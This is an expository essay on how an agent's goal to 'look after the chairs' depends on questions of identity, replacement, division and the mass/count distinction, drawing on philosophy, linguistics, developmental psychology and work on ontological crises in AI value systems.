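# Goals about objects whose identity depends on function and form

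## What is a goal about an object, and what can go wrong with one?

A goal about an object succeeds or fails depending on what happens to a physical thing, such as a chair that should stay usable, a ship that should stay afloat, or a vase that nobody should break. Most objects that people set such goals about are artifacts, which are usually made to serve some function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition, which has three conditions: someone produced the thing intentionally, modified some material to make it, and had a purpose in making it. Wood shavings fail the first condition, because the carver was not trying to make them. An unmodified stick thrown for a dog fails the second. A garden path that people wore into the grass by walking to the vegetables is a hard case, but a wooden chair clearly meets all three conditions.

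Artifacts also break, and people repair them, take them apart and replace their parts. Instructions about chairs seldom mention any of this, but an artificial agent still has to assign some value to a chair in two pieces before it can compare its possible actions.

### Agents, utility functions and world models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "agent" broadly to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. The simplest goals are desired states of the world, and the agent succeeds by bringing one about. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) combines simple goals into more complicated ones, such as that of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault.

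A yes-or-no goal like this cannot rank two partial failures. To rank them, decision theorists use a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to get the highest number it can. When it is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. Under expected utility theory, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a rational agent prefers the action with the higher expected utility.

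Different utility numbers can describe the same behavior. The article *Utility function*, on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of an agent that prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Doubling all the agent's utilities, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what it does. The theory also doesn't require the tenth scoop to add as much utility as the first, or require the agent to like ice cream.

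To find the probabilities, the agent needs a world model, an internal description of the world that it uses to predict what its actions will do. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the term broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and adds that a model need only capture what matters for its purpose. Richens and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a world model gives the approximate probability that an action will lead from one state to another. They proved that any agent that does well enough at goals of several steps must have learned such a model, because someone could reconstruct those probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction gets more accurate as the agent fails less often and manages longer chains of steps.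 But the proof takes as given the set of possible states and which ones count as success, and an agent could know what a saw does to oak without having a rule for whether the result is a failure.

The last term, ontology, means the kinds of things that exist according to a world model, such as atoms, chairs or fields. An agent's ontology limits its goals, because the agent can only give numbers to outcomes that its model can describe. For example, a floor-cleaning robot might represent every chair as an obstacle of a certain width. Nobody could give that robot a goal about one particular chair, because its model doesn't distinguish that chair from the others.

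Whether existing AI systems have utility functions is a separate matter. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the choices large language models make across many scenarios fit an internally consistent utility function, and fit it better in more capable models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used such inferred utilities as incentives, offering models outcomes that they apparently valued in return for better work. It concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences affect what the models do in other contexts. So a system given an order about chairs may not contain a number for each arrangement of chairs. A utility function is still a good way to write down exactly what counts as success under an order, whatever carries the order out.

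### Four chairs and one order

A workshop holds four wooden chairs that weigh 5 kg each, for a total of 20 kg of wood. Three are plain, and the fourth is an heirloom from the owner's grandparent. The owner goes away for a month and tells an agent to "look after the chairs".

The order might express a goal about an amount, which is a goal to have more or less of some stuff: here, to keep 20 kg of wood. No owner would put it like that, but a designer who measured success with a scale under the floor would have given the agent this goal. The order might instead express a goal about a kind, which is a goal to have some number of things of a kind, any of which will do: four chairs. Or it might express a goal about a particular, one individual thing for which no copy will do: the heirloom. (An owner could of course be attached to all four chairs individually. That would make four goals about particulars.)

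English grammar does not help the agent much here. The philosopher W. V. Quine noticed the difficulty in the sentence "I want a sloop", which he discussed in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). The speaker may have a certain sloop in mind, or may want "mere relief from slooplessness". Quine traced the difference to the order of two phrases:

- There is a sloop such that I wish that I have it.
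- I wish that there is a sloop such that I have it.

The first sentence refers to a particular boat and then describes a wish about it, so the wish is a goal about that boat. In the second, the boat appears only inside the wish, and any sloop would satisfy it. Spanish shows this difference in the verb. Someone looking for *un perro que habla* wants a certain talking dog, while someone looking for *un perro que hable* would be content with any dog that talks.

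A utility function has to commit to one interpretation. Looking after things is different from accumulating them, so we assume the agent gets no credit for having more than the owner left behind. Under the goal about an amount, its score is the weight of wood divided by 20 kg, capped at 1. Under the goal about a kind, its score is the number of whole chairs divided by four, also capped at 1. Under the goal about a particular, its score is 1 if the owner still has the heirloom and 0 if someone has destroyed it or taken it away. For now, we also assume that sawing a chair in half destroys it.

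| Goal | Nothing happens | Someone saws a plain chair in half | Someone saws the heirloom in half | Someone swaps the heirloom for an exact replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount: 20 kg of wood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind: four chairs | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Particular: the heirloom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sawing a chair in half leaves two pieces of 2.5 kg each, so the workshop still holds 20 kg of wood (ignoring the sawdust), and on the first reading nothing has gone wrong. The pieces are still wood, but apparently neither is a chair, so on the second reading the owner has lost one chair in four, no matter which one was sawed. On the third reading, the owner has lost either nothing or everything, depending on which chair it was.

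Scores in different rows can't be compared, because doubling every number in one row would not change what the agent does. A drop to 0 in one row therefore can't be called a larger loss than a drop to 0.75 in another. Only the ranking of outcomes within each row matters. In the first column, where nothing happens to the chairs, all three goals are fully met, so an observer who saw only an undisturbed workshop could not tell which goal the agent had. Seeing how the agent ranked sawing up a plain chair might not be enough either, because that leaves both the amount of wood and the heirloom unchanged.

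These goals can lead an agent to make different choices. Suppose the workshop catches fire. The agent can carry out the heirloom for certain, or it can try to drag out the three plain chairs together, with an even chance of saving all three or none. If its score is the fraction of chairs saved, carrying out the heirloom scores 0.25, and trying to save the other three has an expected score of 0.375 (half of 0.75). The scores are the same if the agent measures the fraction of wood saved by weight. An agent with either of those goals leaves the heirloom to burn, while an agent with the goal about the heirloom carries it out. They could make these different choices even if they shared one world model and agreed about every probability.

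### The same chair, and a chair just like it

The replica in the last column is the "same" chair as the heirloom in one sense of the word but not in another. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. Qualitative identity means sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. Even exact likeness, the highest degree, is not numerical identity. The usual way to show this is with Leibniz's Law: if x is y, then everything true of x is true of y. The owner's grandparent sat in the heirloom but never in the replica, so they are two chairs.

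A thing can also change considerably and still be the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. Leibniz's Law need not rule this out, since "cold at noon" and "hot at one o'clock" can both be true of a single pan. A goal about the heirloom therefore needs a rule of persistence, which determines which later object, if any, is the heirloom. Likeness is a poor rule because the replica would count as the heirloom, while the real one would not once it was scratched.

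Whether an object is a chair and whether it is this chair are separate questions. The replica, for example, is a chair but not this chair. Philosophers call the general sort a type and its concrete instances tokens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* explains. If a cousin turned the heirloom into a bookshelf, it would no longer be a chair, but it is less clear whether the owner would still have the same object.

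The obvious way for an agent to find out which kind of goal the owner has is to offer a substitute. Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), uses "unique value" for the value people give to something when they are reluctant to accept even an exactly similar replacement. He contrasts this with people's attitude to a toaster oven, which they would exchange for a functional equivalent. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes two attitudes that would produce such reluctance, and an owner may well have both towards an heirloom: valuing something as the particular valuable thing that it is, and valuing it for its special relation to oneself.

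Something can matter to a person for its own sake and still be replaceable, if the replacement belongs to a narrow enough kind. An owner might feel this way about "a chair from my grandparents' house". Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares two cases. Someone who loses one $10 bill and finds another has nothing to regret, because the bill is useful only for what it buys. Nebel also imagines a person who values a dress for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana, and who loses it while acquiring another of her dresses that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It is not obvious that this person has more to regret than if the dresses had been mere means. This is a reason to doubt that people have goals about kinds for their tools and goals about particulars for whatever they value for its own sake.

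Some experimental evidence suggests that people have goals about particular objects from an early age. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Hood and Bloom showed young children a machine that seemed to copy objects but was really a conjurer's cabinet, into which an accomplice slipped a duplicate. Children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as the toy they took to bed every night, than for a toy that was merely a favorite. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the attachment object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Fear that the machine would do some damage might explain the refusals, but it explains less well why children who saw an apparently perfect copy still asked for the original.

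### What can happen to a chair

Replacing one whole chair with another is the easy case, because we can point to both the old chair and the new one. Other changes leave it unclear what we could point to.

- **Division.** Someone saws a chair in half. The scores above treated this as destruction, but a cut that takes two centimeters off each leg also divides a chair, and hardly anyone would say that it destroys one.
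- **Damage and repair.** A leg snaps, and a carpenter glues it back a week later. Either the workshop had three chairs for that week or a chair that nobody can sit on is still a chair.
- **Replacement of parts.** The carpenter gives the heirloom new legs one year and a new seat the next, until none of the original wood is left. The agent can count four chairs and weigh 20 kg throughout. Only the goal about the heirloom is in doubt.
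- **Dismantling and reassembly.** A mover takes the heirloom apart to get it through a door and puts it together again in the next room. For an hour there is a heap of parts. If the goal is that the heirloom exist at every moment, the agent may have to stop the mover. If the goal is only that the heirloom exist when the owner comes home, the heap may be harmless, provided that the chair in the next room really is the heirloom.

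### When the description changes and the chair does not

In all of these cases the chair changes, and the agent may describe every step correctly, down to where each splinter went, yet lack a rule for deciding whether what remains is still a chair. A goal can also fail when the chairs don't change. Suppose the agent's first world model contains four items of the type "chair", and its utility function counts those items. If the agent then learns a better model that predicts the wood's behavior from its fibers and has no items of that type, the old utility function has nothing to count.

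De Blanc calls this predicament an ontological crisis. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call the general problem ontology identification. The problem is how to take a goal stated in the terms of one ontology and locate those terms in a world model. People state their goals in high-level notions such as "money", but the difficulty remains even for an agent whose task is to produce diamond, which has a precise atomic definition.

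Solving one of these problems need not solve the other. A complete philosophical theory of chairs would settle whether the mended chair counts, but the agent would still have to search its new model for anything the theory applies to. A perfect translation from the old model to the new one would carry over the old gaps.

The LessWrong article *Ontology identification* points out that breaking valued objects down into components can create edge cases that nobody had faced before. Its example is the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and must then decide how much to value a creature that has only some of those parts. Similarly, an agent that represents chairs as indivisible units cannot describe half a chair. Once its model contains legs, seats and joints, it can describe thousands of incomplete chairs, and its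 utility function has to assign a utility to each.

In the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant argues that the true rule for what counts as a diamond need not cover everything, and could leave open a case such as a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and rebuilds. The opposing worry is that without a fact of the matter about such cases, nobody could guarantee that the agent will handle them safely. The first participant may well be right about the concept, but an agent that assigns no value to half a chair cannot compare a plan that produces one with a plan that does not, unless its designer adds an instruction, such as to avoid those cases or ask the owner.

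## Why does half a portion of water count as water when half a chair is not a chair?

If you pour half the water in a glass into a second glass, both glasses contain water. Wood cut in half is likewise still wood, but a chair cut in half is no longer a chair. This is why the same cut led to different scores for the goal about an amount and the goal about a kind. Linguists and philosophers have mostly studied this contrast through nouns, because English speakers mark it whenever they choose between "much" and "many".

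### Mass nouns and count nouns

Count nouns, such as "chair", take numerals and a plural, while mass nouns, such as "water" and "furniture", take neither. Other tests usually sort nouns the same way. The table combines tests from Moltmann's *On the Semantics and the Ontology of the Mass-Count Distinction* (2025), Lasersohn's *Mass Nouns and Plurals*, and Sutton's *Topics in Mereological Semantics and Genericity* (2024).

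| Test | Count noun | Mass noun |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | "chairs" | none, unless the meaning changes |
| Numeral | "four chairs" | not "four water" |
| Words for quantity | "many chairs", "few chairs" | "much water", "little water" |
| "Number" or "amount" | "a great number of chairs" | "a large amount of water" |
| Singular with no article | not "I see chair" | "I see water" |
| Adjectives of size and shape | "a round chair" | not "round mud" |

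Plurals resemble mass nouns in some ways. Both "chairs" and "water" can appear without an article, as in "I see chairs", and both can follow "most", while the singular "chair" can do neither. An account of what these nouns mean has to explain why "chairs" is like "water" in these ways and "chair" is not.

### Parts and sums

The usual account starts from the notion of a part, which obeys three rules. Everything is a part of itself, a part of a part is a part of the whole, and two things that are parts of each other are the same thing. A proper part is any part other than the whole. The sum of x and y, written x ⊕ y, is what the two make up together, even if they are far apart. (Sutton warns that there is a sum of Angela Merkel and the Moon, though probably no single object that is identical with it.)

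Three properties of a term T follow, with y < x meaning that y is a proper part of x:

- **Cumulative:** if T is true of x and of y, it is true of x ⊕ y.
- **Divisive:** if T is true of x, and y < x, then T is true of y.
- **Quantized:** if T is true of x and of y, then y is not a proper part of x.

Lasersohn traces the idea of cumulative terms to Quine's 1960 book *Word and Object* and the idea of divisive terms to a 1973 paper by Cheng. The linguist Manfred Krifka defined quantized terms in the 1980s.

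"Water" is cumulative, because the water in two glasses taken together is water. It also seems divisive, because any part of the water in a glass is water. "Chair" is neither, since two chairs do not make up a chair and a leg is not a chair. Quine pointed out that, for words like "chair", there is more to learn: a child who learns "apple" must learn "how much counts as an apple, and how much as another", which nobody needs to learn about water.

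"Chair" is quantized instead, since no chair has another chair as a proper part. This is a slight idealization, because everything in a chair except one splinter is also shaped like a chair and would be one if it stood alone. Treating "chair" as quantized means not counting that smaller object as a chair while it is part of the larger one.

"Chairs" is cumulative, like "water", and it is not quantized, since any three chairs include two chairs. Whether it is divisive depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are smaller groups, then every part is chairs, down to a single chair. This requires counting one chair as "chairs", which Lasersohn justifies by noting that "No horses are in the corral" is false when one horse is there. If the parts include legs and splinters, "chairs" is not divisive.

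Link (1983), in *The Logical Analysis of Plurals and Mass Terms*, kept these two senses of "part" separate with two structures called lattices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Atomicity and Its Relevance to the Mass/Count Distinction* builds a small example from three individuals, and the four chairs in the workshop can be arranged the same way. The bottom row of the lattice has the four single chairs. Above them are the six pairs, then the four groups of three, and at the top the group of all four, for a total of 15 elements. "Chair" is true only of the bottom row, while "chairs" is true of all 15 elements. The lattice contains no legs, because a leg is not one of the chairs.

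The other lattice contains portions of matter, such as the wood of chair a or the wood in its left half. It has no bottom row, because Link assumed that every portion of matter has smaller portions. Pinkal (2010), in *Semantic Theory*, connects the lattices with a function h, which takes each chair or group of chairs to the matter it consists of. The function respects sums:

h(a ⊕ b) = h(a) ⊕ h(b)

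The wood of two chairs together is the wood of one plus the wood of the other. Because a chair and its wood are treated as separate things, different things can be true of them. In Link's example, a ring is new but the gold in it is old. Philosophers use the term "constitution" for the relation between the ring and its gold.

If someone saws up chair a, the lattice of chairs shrinks from 15 elements to seven: three single chairs, three pairs and one group of three. The lattice of matter still contains every portion of wood it had before, except perhaps some sawdust, although some portions now lie in two places.

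### Measuring and counting

People measure water and count chairs. Both give numbers, and both numbers add up, but not over the same divisions. If w is weight, then

w(x ⊕ y) = w(x) + w(y)

whenever x and y have no part in common. Let n be the number of whole chairs. The same equation holds for n when x and y are separate groups of whole chairs, so that two chairs and two more make four. But if x and y are the left and right halves of one intact chair, then n(x) and n(y) are both 0, and n(x ⊕ y) is 1.

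The difference matters even if nobody cuts a chair. Suppose the agent takes stock of a workshop by drawing a line across the floor and adding up what is on each side. One chair stands to the left of the line, two stand to the right, and a fourth stands across it with half its weight on either side. The wood weighs 7.5 kg on the left and 12.5 kg on the right, which adds up to the correct total of 20 kg. But counting the whole chairs on each side gives one and two, for a total of three, although the workshop has four undamaged chairs. To count them correctly, the agent has to know where each chair begins and ends, which it doesn't need to know to weigh the wood.

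Now someone saws the fourth chair in half along the line. The weight on each side stays the same, but the count of three, which was wrong before the cut, is now correct. The number of chairs, unlike the weight, depends on how the matter is arranged, and the cut changed that arrangement while moving hardly any matter.

"Wood" is roughly divisive, but "20 kg of wood" is not, since half of it weighs 10 kg. Divisiveness therefore doesn't explain why a goal about an amount of wood is still met after the wood is sawn up.

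| Term | Cumulative | Divisive | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water", "wood" | yes | yes, down to a certain size | no |
| "chair" | no | no | yes |
| "chairs" | yes | only into smaller groups of chairs | no |
| "20 kg of wood" | no | no | yes |
| "exactly four chairs" | no | no | yes |

The last two rows are the same, yet sawing can spoil only one of these goals. "20 kg of wood" is safe because its number comes from a measurement that ignores how the wood is arranged. To find out whether a goal will still hold after an object is divided, a designer should therefore look at how the agent gets the number.

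Ordinary speakers are sensitive to the difference. Lasersohn compares "Most change is copper" with "Most coins are copper". The first can mean that the copper coins outweigh the rest, but the second can only mean that they outnumber the rest. For a purse with four light copper coins and three heavy silver ones, "Most coins are copper" is true, but "Most change is copper" is false if the speaker means weight.

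### How many times can water be halved?

A 250 ml glass of water holds about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, so someone could halve it a little over 80 times before reaching a single molecule, and half a water molecule is not water. The strict definition of "divisive" therefore fails for "water", the word that seemed to fit it best.

The linguist Harry Bunt defended the definition in 1985 by arguing that English speakers use "water" as if it were endlessly divisible, whatever chemists have found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Mass Expressions* objects that nobody could test this claim, because it sets aside the cases that would refute it. Pelletier, in *Mass Terms*, adds that almost everyone now believes water has smallest parts, so speakers can't have endless divisibility in mind either. Link's account cannot easily give up the assumption of endless divisibility, because if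 portions of matter had smallest parts, his model could no longer distinguish them from single things.

These objections seem decisive against divisiveness as a definition of mass nouns. But there is still a large practical difference between something that stops being water after 80 halvings and something that stops being a chair after one. Being water also depends on arrangement, but dividing water with a jug or a knife doesn't disturb how the hydrogen and oxygen atoms are arranged in each molecule, so each half is still water. Being a chair depends on how a seat and legs fit together across half a meter or more, and sawing a chair in half destroys that arrangement.

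The safety of goals about amounts also has a limit. Wood is cellular, so burning a chair destroys the wood even if a sealed chamber keeps every atom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) gives a similar example, in which an electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. All the matter remains, but none of it is water. An agent that had to keep 20 kg of wood could permit any amount of sawing but would have to prevent a fire, whereas one that had to keep 20 kg of matter could let the chairs burn as long as it trapped the smoke.

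### Chair all over the floor

Another, more everyday problem with the tests for mass and count nouns is that speakers move nouns from one use to the other. In 1975 Pelletier imagined a "universal grinder", a machine that grinds any object into small bits. If someone puts a hat in, speakers can say there is hat all over the floor. After an accident with a chair, they could also say there is chair all over the floor.

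Speakers also make the opposite shift. A customer who orders "two waters" wants two glasses or bottles. Semanticists speak of a "universal packager" that turns stuff into portions. A wine list that offers "three wines" probably offers three kinds. Pelletier points out that "How many scotches are on the table?" can have three different true answers, depending on whether the speaker is counting individual servings, standard serving sizes or kinds of scotch.

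Some nouns shift between mass and count more easily than others. Chierchia, in *Mass Nouns, Vagueness and Semantic Variation*, notes that "three beers" is natural, while "I drank three bloods" needs a setting such as a bar for vampires. But nearly every noun can shift in the right context. Pelletier concludes that labeling nouns "mass" or "count" in a dictionary would be useless, since the label would never rule out a sentence. It is probably better to apply the labels to particular uses of a noun.

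The terms "cumulative", "divisive" and "quantized" must then also describe uses of a noun. In "chair all over the floor", "chair" is cumulative, and roughly divisive down to small splinters. In "two waters", the implied unit, a glass of water, is quantized. If an agent took "keep the chair" in the ground-up sense, it could truthfully report after the chair was sawn up that the workshop still contained the same amount of chair.

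### Vague units

If divisiveness doesn't explain why people can't say "four water", something else must. Chierchia's answer is that mass nouns are vague about their units.

Every noun is somewhat vague. If a surgeon removed parts of a cat one by one, at some point it would stop being a cat, and nobody could say exactly when. But many animals are clearly cats. However someone made the word "cat" precise, it would be true of those animals and not of any proper part of them. Chierchia calls such things stable atoms, meaning that they are among the smallest things the noun is true of, however it is made precise. He holds that people can count with a noun only if it has stable atoms.

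Different ways of making the word "rice" precise give different smallest amounts of rice, and no item is a smallest amount on all of them. If a child claims to have finished the rice and one grain is left, a parent will not object, so one grain is too little to count for that purpose. For another purpose, a grain counts as rice, and so does half a grain or the rice flour in a cake. People can still weigh rice, because weighing it doesn't require units of rice.

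An agent might confuse doubt about whether something is a chair with doubt about what to count, but the account separates them. Suppose one of the four chairs has lost a leg. It is still a chair under a loose definition of "chair" but not under a strict one. The other three are chairs either way, so the count is three or four, and only the damaged one is in doubt. But if the owner asked how many woods were in the workshop, the agent would not know what to count, even if every piece were in perfect condition. Vagueness about whether something is a chair therefore does not make chairs uncountable.

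Vague units explain "water" and "mud" better than they explain some other nouns. Sutton and Filip, in *A probabilistic, mereological account of the mass/count distinction*, note that "lentil" is a count noun in English but its Czech equivalent, *čočka*, is a mass noun, even though the smallest amounts of lentils should be equally vague in both languages. Sutton reports that Chierchia's theory needs an extra operation, which divides the stuff in a standard way, to allow for count nouns like "lentil". "Furniture" poses the opposite problem, because it is a mass noun although its pieces are usually easy to tell apart. Chierchia calls such words "fake mass nouns" and explains them separately.

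### What makes something one thing?

Moltmann compares three accounts of the distinction, which differ over what it takes for something to count as one.

The extension-based account, which goes back to Quine and Link, distinguishes count nouns from mass nouns by the set of things each noun is true of. For a count noun, nothing in the set is a proper part of anything else in it. For a mass noun, the set is cumulative and, in the stricter versions, divisive. Moltmann's main objection is that some count nouns break the rule for count nouns. Part of a line is a line, and something similar is true of "sequence" and "fence". Susan Rothstein proposed that the context picks out a set of lines that don't contain one another, and that the rule holds within that set. Moltmann replies that "There are lots of portions of wine in this bottle" is odd but meaningful, even though the portions overlap. Someone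 can still count two lines when one contains the other.

For nouns like "stick", cutting an object can raise the count, since breaking a stick in half usually gives two sticks. An agent that had to keep at least four sticks could meet its goal by breaking one long stick into four, but it could not do the same with a chair.

The integrity-based account, which has roots in Aristotle, is about the things themselves. A count noun presents something as a whole with a form or a boundary, and a mass noun does not. Moltmann takes a simple definition of such a whole from the philosopher Peter Simons. Something is an integrated whole under a given relation, such as sticking firmly together, if a chain of that relation links any two of its parts and no chain links them to anything outside. A chair meets this definition because its parts stick to each other and not to the floor. If the chair is sawn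 in half, each half meets it too, so the definition explains why the halves are two things but not why neither is a chair. Moltmann allows for more demanding wholes, whose parts must also play certain functional roles, and a chair is presumably one of them.

The objection to this account comes from pairs such as "the rice John just ate" and "the portion of rice John just ate". The rice has the same boundaries under both descriptions, but only the portion can be one of several things, such as "one of the portions of food he ate today". Being one thing, in the sense that matters for counting, is therefore different from being an integrated whole. Moltmann developed a version of the integrity-based account in the 1990s but has since concluded that the approach "can ultimately not be correct".

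The reference-based account explains the difference by how words refer. "The ten students" refers to ten people at once, rather than to a single object that has them as parts. Similarly, "the wine" might refer in its own way, to something that is neither one nor many. Nicolas reports in *Plurals, mass nouns and reference* that linguists generally think ordinary logic is enough once sums are added to it, while some philosophers want a separate logic for plurals and another for mass nouns. The philosopher Thomas McKay has developed the proposal for mass nouns furthest. Moltmann considers it unproven, partly because McKay's system distinguishes mass reference by little more than a choice of symbols and a special word for "part".

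Moltmann's objection to the integrity-based account is a good one if the aim is to explain English grammar. It matters less to the workshop owner, who wants chairs that hold together and support a person. Sawn pieces would not meet that goal, even if they were a countable portion of chair.

### Does grammar show anything about the world?

The grammatical difference between "water" and "chair" may reflect a real division between stuff and things, or it may be only a habit of speech. *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* collects several reasons, none of them about nouns, to believe the division is real. Destroying a sandcastle leaves one fewer thing in the world but no less sand. The water in a snowball existed before the snowball did. The wood of a desk can still exist when it is scattered, while the desk depends on its parts staying together.

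Experiments with children are also strong evidence that people do not get the distinction between objects and substances from grammar. Chierchia describes work by the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke that contradicts Quine's view that children have no notion of an object until they learn the grammar for it. Infants a few months old already expect objects, but not substances, to have boundaries, move as wholes and stay distinct when they collide. In a 1991 study with Nancy Soja, two-year-olds heard a new word for something unfamiliar. If it was an object, they applied the word to other objects of the same sort, whatever the material. If it was a substance, they applied the word to the same material in other shapes. These experiments are weaker evidence that the distinction exists in the world, since evolution might have given infants a useful way of seeing things that physicists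 would not recognize.

Languages divide nouns into count and mass more similarly than chance would predict. Sutton and Filip report that the words for "chair", "dog" and "boy" are count nouns in English, Finnish and German, and that the words for "mud", "blood" and "air" are mass nouns in all three. Languages differ mostly on words for things in between, such as lentils and footwear. Chierchia claims that no language treats its basic word for blood as a count noun. A possible exception is Yudja, an Amazonian language whose speakers can say "three blood" for three drops of blood. Sutton considers that case open.

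Some similar nouns differ in whether they are mass or count for no apparent reason, which counts against the view that the distinction reflects the things themselves. Pelletier asks what about garlic makes "garlic" a mass noun when "onion" is a count noun, and asks the same about "baklava" and "brownies". The things can't explain the difference between "foliage" and "leaves", because both nouns describe the same things. Russian uses a mass noun, *klubnika*, for strawberries, while English uses a count noun. The distinction may not be universal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dëne Sųłiné, a language of northwestern Canada, arguably lacks it, though Chierchia cites evidence that its speakers combine numerals with the word for "ball" but not with the word for "meat".

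Even setting grammar aside, philosophers disagree about whether both things and stuff exist. Many hold that there are only things, and that "the water in the tub" refers to a sum of molecules, or simply to many molecules. Alan Sidelle has argued that there is only stuff, and that chopping down a tree changes some stuff rather than ending an object. An article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the same reasoning would also rule out water, since splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen could be just a change in something more basic. It concludes that the mass/count distinction is a poor basis for claims about what exists, though there may be other grounds for separating stuff from things.

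That conclusion seems right, and an agent can act on it without settling the metaphysics. If someone saws a chair in half, speakers of a language with no plural would find the same weight of wood and the same broken chair as anyone else would. The grammar of an order can mislead, however. When an owner says "look after the furniture", the mass noun is no reason to give the agent a goal about an amount.

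## How should broken chairs, half chairs and furniture be counted?

Suppose someone saws one of the four workshop chairs in half and burns one of the halves. The goal about a kind, as scored so far, gives no credit for the remaining half, so the three whole chairs give a score of 0.75. An owner might count three and a half chairs, for a score of 0.875. A four-year-old would quite likely count four, for a score of 1.

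### Two and a half oranges

Salmon (1997), in *Wholes, Parts, and Numbers*, posed a puzzle about fractional counts. Three whole oranges are on a table. Salmon cuts one in half, eats one half and leaves the other. Any schoolchild can say that two and a half oranges remain. But the remaining half either is an orange or is not. If it is, there are three oranges on the table, and if it isn't, there are only two, so the schoolchild is wrong either way.

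Salmon found the puzzle while teaching logic at Princeton. Logicians can define "there are exactly two Fs" without using any numbers:

∃x ∃y (Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

There are exactly two Fs when some x and some y are both Fs, they are different things, and any F is one or the other of them. This is counting by identity, because the number depends only on which Fs are the same thing and which are different. One student asked why "at least two, but not at least three" had to mean exactly two, when it could mean two and a half. It has to under this definition, because each object adds one to the count if it is an F and nothing otherwise.

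The obvious solutions don't work well. The schoolchild can't be counting pieces of orange, because there are three of those. The child doesn't seem to be measuring the quantity of orange either, since a yard with one pumpkin of a few ounces and another of 600 pounds contains exactly two pumpkins. Salmon also considers reading "two and a half oranges" as "exactly two oranges and exactly one half-orange", but this implies that there are exactly two oranges, which someone who answers "two and a half" seems to be denying.

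Salmon tentatively offers, as his preferred solution, the view that things have a number only relative to a sort. Suppose two whole oranges and a half orange are on a table. Relative to "orange", the half counts for ½ and the total is two and a half. Relative to "detached piece of orange", it counts for 1 and the total is three. Relative to "whole orange", it counts for 0 and the total is two.

Liebesman (2016), in *Counting as a Type of Measuring*, starts from the similar observation that when two and a half bagels are on the table, it is false that there are exactly two. He concludes that people count with a kind of measure that is sensitive to partial bagels. (Another of his papers is titled *We Do Not Count by Identity*.) If that is right, counting chairs is more like weighing wood than it first appears, although anyone counting them still has to know what one whole chair is.

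Snyder and Barlew (2019), in *How To Count 2½ Oranges*, defend the traditional view and argue that such phrases are ambiguous. "There are four oranges in the punch" can mean that someone dropped in four oranges as decoration or poured in four oranges' worth of pulp. To show that Salmon's case involves counting, they imagine two tables with two and a half oranges each, where the oranges on one table are half the size of those on the other. The tables have the same number of oranges but may not have the same amount. In their view, the schoolchild is counting two whole oranges and one half-orange separately, and strictly speaking there are only two oranges.

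The example of the small oranges shows that people aren't simply measuring pulp in units of a typical orange. It is weaker evidence against Salmon's view, because a half could count as ½ by being half of the orange it came from, whatever that orange's size. The remaining disagreement is over whether "exactly two" is false or only incomplete, and intuitions about that are not very firm.

Salmon himself raises a harder problem for fractional counting, which concerns adding fractions. If a table holds 2½ oranges and someone adds half of another, the sum is 3, but it is odd to say that the table now holds three oranges. Two half-gallons of juice in a tank make a gallon, but halves of two different oranges are still two halves, and the left halves of two different chairs are even less like a chair.

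Salmon also notices that "two and one-half television sets in the storage room" sounds strange. This is plausibly because half an orange provides about half as much food as a whole one, while half a television shows no picture. Chairs are more like televisions in this respect.

### Children and broken forks

Young children often use a simpler rule and count every separate piece. Shipley and Shepperson (1990) asked preschoolers to count "the forks" or "the things" in sets that included broken objects. The wording changed how adults counted, but not how the children did. The children counted every separate piece in 89% of responses with one arrangement of the objects and 56% with another. Some children mentally put the pieces back together and counted them as one fork.

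Young children's habit of counting each separate piece is hard to change. In *The robustness of pre-school children's tendency to count discrete physical objects*, Fletcher and Pine (2009) tested 32 children aged three and four, some of whom watched a "naughty Ted" break the object. Most children still counted the halves as two. In a second experiment, the researchers taught children to count two parts as one whole. Only eight children, a third of the group, benefited, and four of them had gone back to counting pieces two or three days later.

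Children do something similar when they don't have to count. In *Piecing together numerical language*, Brooks, Pogue and Barner (2011) asked children whether a character with two whole shoes or one with a single shoe cut into three had more shoes. Nearly 80% of the responses treated each piece as a shoe. But when shown a fork broken in two and asked what the character had, the children said something like "two forks" only a third of the time. They also didn't count pieces that had familiar names of their own.

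Psychologists have explained this behavior in several ways. Shipley and Shepperson thought that children are disposed to count separate physical objects and have yet to learn that part of a fork is not a fork. Wagner and Carey (2003) found a similar tendency with events. When a cartoon character painted a flower in several steps, children tended to count the steps. But if children simply thought each piece was a fork, they should have said "two forks" more often.

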